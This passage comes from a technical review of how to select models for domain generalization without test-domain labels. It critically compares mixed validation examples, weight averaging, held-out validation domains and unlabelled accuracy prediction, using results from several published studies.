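Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, replace the validation set with artificial examples. They adapt Mixup, a method that averages pairs of training examples. For each new example, they pick two inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same label, draw a random weight w between 0 and 1, and compute

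x = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂

The new example keeps the shared label. If x₁ is a painting of a dog and x₂ is a sketch of a dog, the new example is the two pictures overlaid. The method selects the candidate model with the highest accuracy on these mixed examples.

Lu and colleagues justify the method with the divergence bound, which is tighter if the validation data is closer to the test domain. They argue that an ordinary validation set contains the training domains in fixed proportions, whereas mixing covers every possible proportion and so can get closer to the test domain. They assume that only the inputs change between domains, not the relation between inputs and labels, so the method isn't meant for a reversed correlation like the one in Colored MNIST.

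The flaw in this argument is that averaging images is different from mixing domains. A mixture of domains contains some paintings and some sketches, whereas averaging a painting with a sketch produces an image that is neither. The argument does not show that these averaged images are closer to photographs than the originals are. Even a tighter bound on each model's error would not guarantee a better ranking.

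The reported gains are large on data from wearable sensors. Lu and colleagues applied their techniques to DANN, an algorithm that tries to make features from different domains indistinguishable. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 89.7% on one dataset of physical activities, from 71.2% to 74.9% on another and from 74.7% to 80.4% on a third. On PACS it rose only from 82.1% to 83.0%, and they say they are unsure whether that gain is significant.

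But these figures reflect both the new validation set and a new training method, which uses a different set of mixed examples to balance DANN's objectives. When Lu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, each could slightly lower accuracy in some test domains, although using both was best on average. They also cut the sensor recordings into windows that overlap by half, so data may have leaked between the training and validation sets, making ordinary validation a weaker baseline than usual. The headline results are therefore weak evidence on whether validating with mixed examples leads to better model choices.

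### Averaging weights during training

Researchers often use pooled validation to choose a checkpoint as well as hyperparameters. Choosing a checkpoint is difficult because test-domain accuracy can fluctuate a lot during training while validation accuracy hardly changes. Averaging the network's weights over many training updates smooths out these fluctuations and produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than any checkpoint.

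*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) uses the validation loss to decide which weights to average. Averaging starts once the loss has stopped improving for three checks, and it includes the weights after every update. It ends when the loss has stayed more than 30% (20% on VLCS) above its level at the start of averaging for six checks.

SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on DomainBed's five natural-image datasets, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM results. Part of this difference comes from training three times as long on DomainNet, which alone raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. ERM averaged 64.2% when Cha and colleagues ran it under their own conditions, so 2.7 points is a fairer estimate of SWAD's gain.

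SWAD needs validation data to set its averaging interval, and Cha and colleagues also used validation data to tune its three settings, although they describe the method as free of model selection. In a test on PACS and VLCS, SWAD's interval gave an average accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 82.4% for the interval with the best validation accuracy and 81.7% for a fixed interval covering the last 1,000 updates. Validation data therefore helped to find a reasonable interval, but maximising validation accuracy did not improve on SWAD's simple stopping rule.

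Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found little need to choose the averaging interval. They average all the weights from the 100th update onwards, periodically measure the averaged network's validation accuracy, and keep the version with the highest accuracy. They also measured the Spearman correlation between validation and test-domain accuracy during each run. The table gives the mean correlation over each dataset's test domains, calculated from their results, along with test-domain accuracy.

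| Dataset | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, averaged | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 | 66.6% | 70.6% |
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 43.6% | 46.0% |

The correlation rose in 19 of the 22 test domains. The largest increase on TerraIncognita was at camera location L38, from 0.12 to 0.83. The correlation fell in two of the VLCS domains and for photographs in PACS, where it went from 0.09 to −0.38.

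Correlation can rise without validation getting better at finding the best checkpoint. Averaging makes both accuracy curves smoother, and if both rise throughout training, their correlation is 1 and the last checkpoint is best. This probably explains the perfect correlations on DomainNet, where a developer could have kept the final network without validating. The practical benefit of averaging is that choosing a poor checkpoint sacrifices less accuracy.

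Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy correlated poorly with test-domain accuracy across separately trained networks, with or without averaging, so averaging did not solve the problem of choosing between runs. They avoid that choice by combining the outputs of six averaged networks. This raised mean accuracy on the five datasets to 68.0%, compared with 66.5% for individual averaged networks and 66.8% for combinations of six ordinary ones. Their search used a single learning rate and batch size, so the pool probably contained few bad networks. Combining every network from a wider search could work less well.

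Averaging produces networks that were not among the original candidates, so these gains do not show that it is a better selection rule. Averaging also improves accuracy on familiar data, raising it from 94.4% to 96.8% when Arpit and colleagues trained and tested on all four PACS styles together.

Researchers disagree about why averaging helps. Cha and colleagues attribute it to flatter minima, but SAM, another method that seeks flat minima, did worse than ERM on TerraIncognita in their comparison. Arpit and colleagues argue that an averaged network behaves approximately like an ensemble of the networks it averages, so the errors specific to each one tend to cancel. Neither explanation implies that a developer should choose the flattest of several finished networks, and doing so worked less well than pooled validation in the protein and molecular experiments.

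On OfficeHome, Liu and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints' weights improved accuracy more than reliability-aware selection did. Checkpoints chosen for accuracy scored 60.9% in the test domain, those chosen for reliability scored 61.0%, and an approximation of SWAD scored 62.6%. The averaged network needed new normalization statistics, the running means and variances that many networks use to rescale their internal values. Its accuracy fell to 48.4% when it used statistics from one of the original checkpoints.

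### A separate labelled domain

A developer with enough domains can keep one out of training and use it only for validation. Unlike LODO, this scores the final model itself on an unfamiliar domain. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) follows the WILDS collection in using a separate validation domain for the Camelyon17 tissue images, and also uses one for the NICO photographs. It uses pooled validation for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Because it does not compare the two rules on the same dataset, its results cannot show which one selects better.

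A separate domain is useful only if models that do well there also do well in the test domain. Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift that help to explain when this might hold. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two domains, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but are related to the label differently. They define its size as

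½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

where p and q are probabilities in the two domains. The outer sum is over the values z of the shared features that do not determine the label (an integral if they are continuous), and the inner sum is over the labels y.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label for 85% of the pool and 10% of the hardest test domain. If both colours are equally common, the correlation shift between them due to colour is 0.75. A separate validation domain in which colour matches the label 80% of the time has a correlation shift of only 0.05 from the pool. Although technically a new domain, it would still favour the colour model. The diversity shift is zero in both cases because no colour is new.

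A new hospital could have unfamiliar scanners but the same misleading link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Validating there would test whether a model works with new equipment, but not whether it relies on the tubes. Ye and colleagues' method needs labelled data from both domains to estimate the two kinds of shift, so a developer cannot use it to check in advance that a validation domain resembles the test domain.

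In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption on models that answer questions by marking part of a passage. The models, all trained on the SQuAD dataset, included five widely downloaded ones and others that the researchers trained themselves.

Earlier research had identified shortcuts that question-answering models use, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it doesn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative fall in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

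They then ranked the models by accuracy on each of six datasets and compared each ranking with the order from least to most reliant on shortcuts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The last column of the table is from a separate experiment, which trained a new model on each dataset and measured its average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

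| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation (familiar) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

With no ties, a τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, little better than chance. Two of the five unfamiliar datasets were therefore much worse than ordinary validation at showing which models relied on shortcuts. NewsQA ranked the models well overall, but choosing the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could still give one that relied 23% more on shortcuts.

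Štefánik and colleagues partly attribute these results to shortcuts that the datasets share, since a model can score well in the validation domain by using a shortcut that also works there. But shared shortcuts don't explain the differences between datasets. TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking, even though training on it produced a model almost five times as reliant on shortcuts as training on SQuAD did. The researchers suggest that scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions may instead reflect how well models handle unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of text.

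The comparison somewhat favours ordinary validation, because the researchers used SQuAD's validation questions to measure both accuracy on familiar data and reliance on shortcuts. It also covers only known shortcuts, and a model that relies less on them is not necessarily more accurate in a given new domain. Still, it is good evidence that data from a different source isn't automatically better for validation. This is consistent with the hospital experiments, in which a separate validation domain clearly helped only when the researchers added a strong misleading feature and chose a domain that exposed it.

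### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled test data

Someone with a camera at a new site may have thousands of photographs from it but no labels. Several methods, including Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), use such unlabeled data to predict how accurate each candidate model will be.

1. Measure a candidate's accuracy on labelled validation data. Suppose it classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly.
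2. Find the confidence threshold that 900 of those images exceed, for example 0.7.
3. Run the candidate on unlabelled images from the new site and count how many exceed the same threshold.
4. If 640 of 1,000 do, predict an accuracy of 64%.
5. Repeat this for every candidate, with a separate threshold for each, and choose the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

ATC assumes that the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy stays roughly the same in the new domain. Other methods use different signals. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same after small changes to the input, and agreement measures how often a model gives the same answers as other models. COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the test data with the true labels in the validation data.

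In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance for the four methods with the best overall results. The last three datasets contain only the subgroup on which models tend to do worst.

| Test data | ATC | Invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
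| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| OfficeHome | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| VLCS | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
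| CheXpert: women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods did well on artificial corruptions and some changes of style or background. They did much worse on camera-trap photos, where none of the ten reached 0.7 on either TerraIncognita or iWildCam.

The worst failures occurred where a spurious feature linked a subgroup to the wrong label. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and most men have dark hair. Yu and colleagues explain that models confidently classify blond men as not blond. High confidence in these cases reflects reliance on the misleading feature rather than accuracy, and models that share this mistake also agree.

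Each of these subgroups contains only one true label, which could cause problems even without a spurious feature. COTT in particular assumes that the mix of labels changes little. To test whether having a single label causes the failures, Yu and colleagues applied five methods, including ATC, invariance and agreement but not COTT, to one PACS category at a time. Average correlations for the seven categories were between 0.64 and 0.79. A single label therefore does not explain why those five methods failed, and the spurious feature is a more likely cause.

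Yu and colleagues do not include validation accuracy as a baseline in their main results, so those results do not show whether unlabelled data improves on pooled validation. In Zaveri's experiments, pooled validation had correlations of 0.94 on OfficeHome and 0.81 on VLCS, about as high as the best results from Yu and colleagues. But the two studies used very different sets of models. Zaveri varied hyperparameters, while Yu and colleagues used two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds for these datasets, so their correlations may largely reflect differences between strong and weak pretraining.

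As with pooled validation, a signal with a high overall correlation can still misorder the models it ranks highest. In one test on NICO++, ATC's correlation was 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. The opposite happened on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where a method called MaNo had a correlation of 0.42 overall but 0.93 among the models it ranked in the top tenth.

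### Costs and the failures each option addresses

| Option | Extra data | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-aware selection | None | Computing two more scores per checkpoint | Poor probability estimates |
| Mixed validation examples | None | Creating the examples | Validation inputs too unlike the test domain |
| Weight averaging | None | Storing averaged weights; for SWAD, two to six times as many validation checks | Unstable accuracy between checkpoints |
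| Combining six averaged networks | None | Running six networks for every prediction | Unreliable choice between training runs |
| Separate validation domain | Labelled data from another domain | Losing that domain for training | Reliance on a feature that fails there too |
| Accuracy prediction | Unlabelled test-domain data | Collecting inputs and running every candidate on them | Changes in inputs that also lower confidence |

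Weight averaging has the best evidence of improving accuracy with little extra computation, but it would not correct the choice between the shape and colour models in Colored MNIST. Correcting that choice requires labelled data from a domain where colour no longer predicts the label. A developer who has such a domain may do better to train on it than to reserve it for validation. In Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiment, adding one to the training data nearly doubled ERM's accuracy on the hardest test domain.
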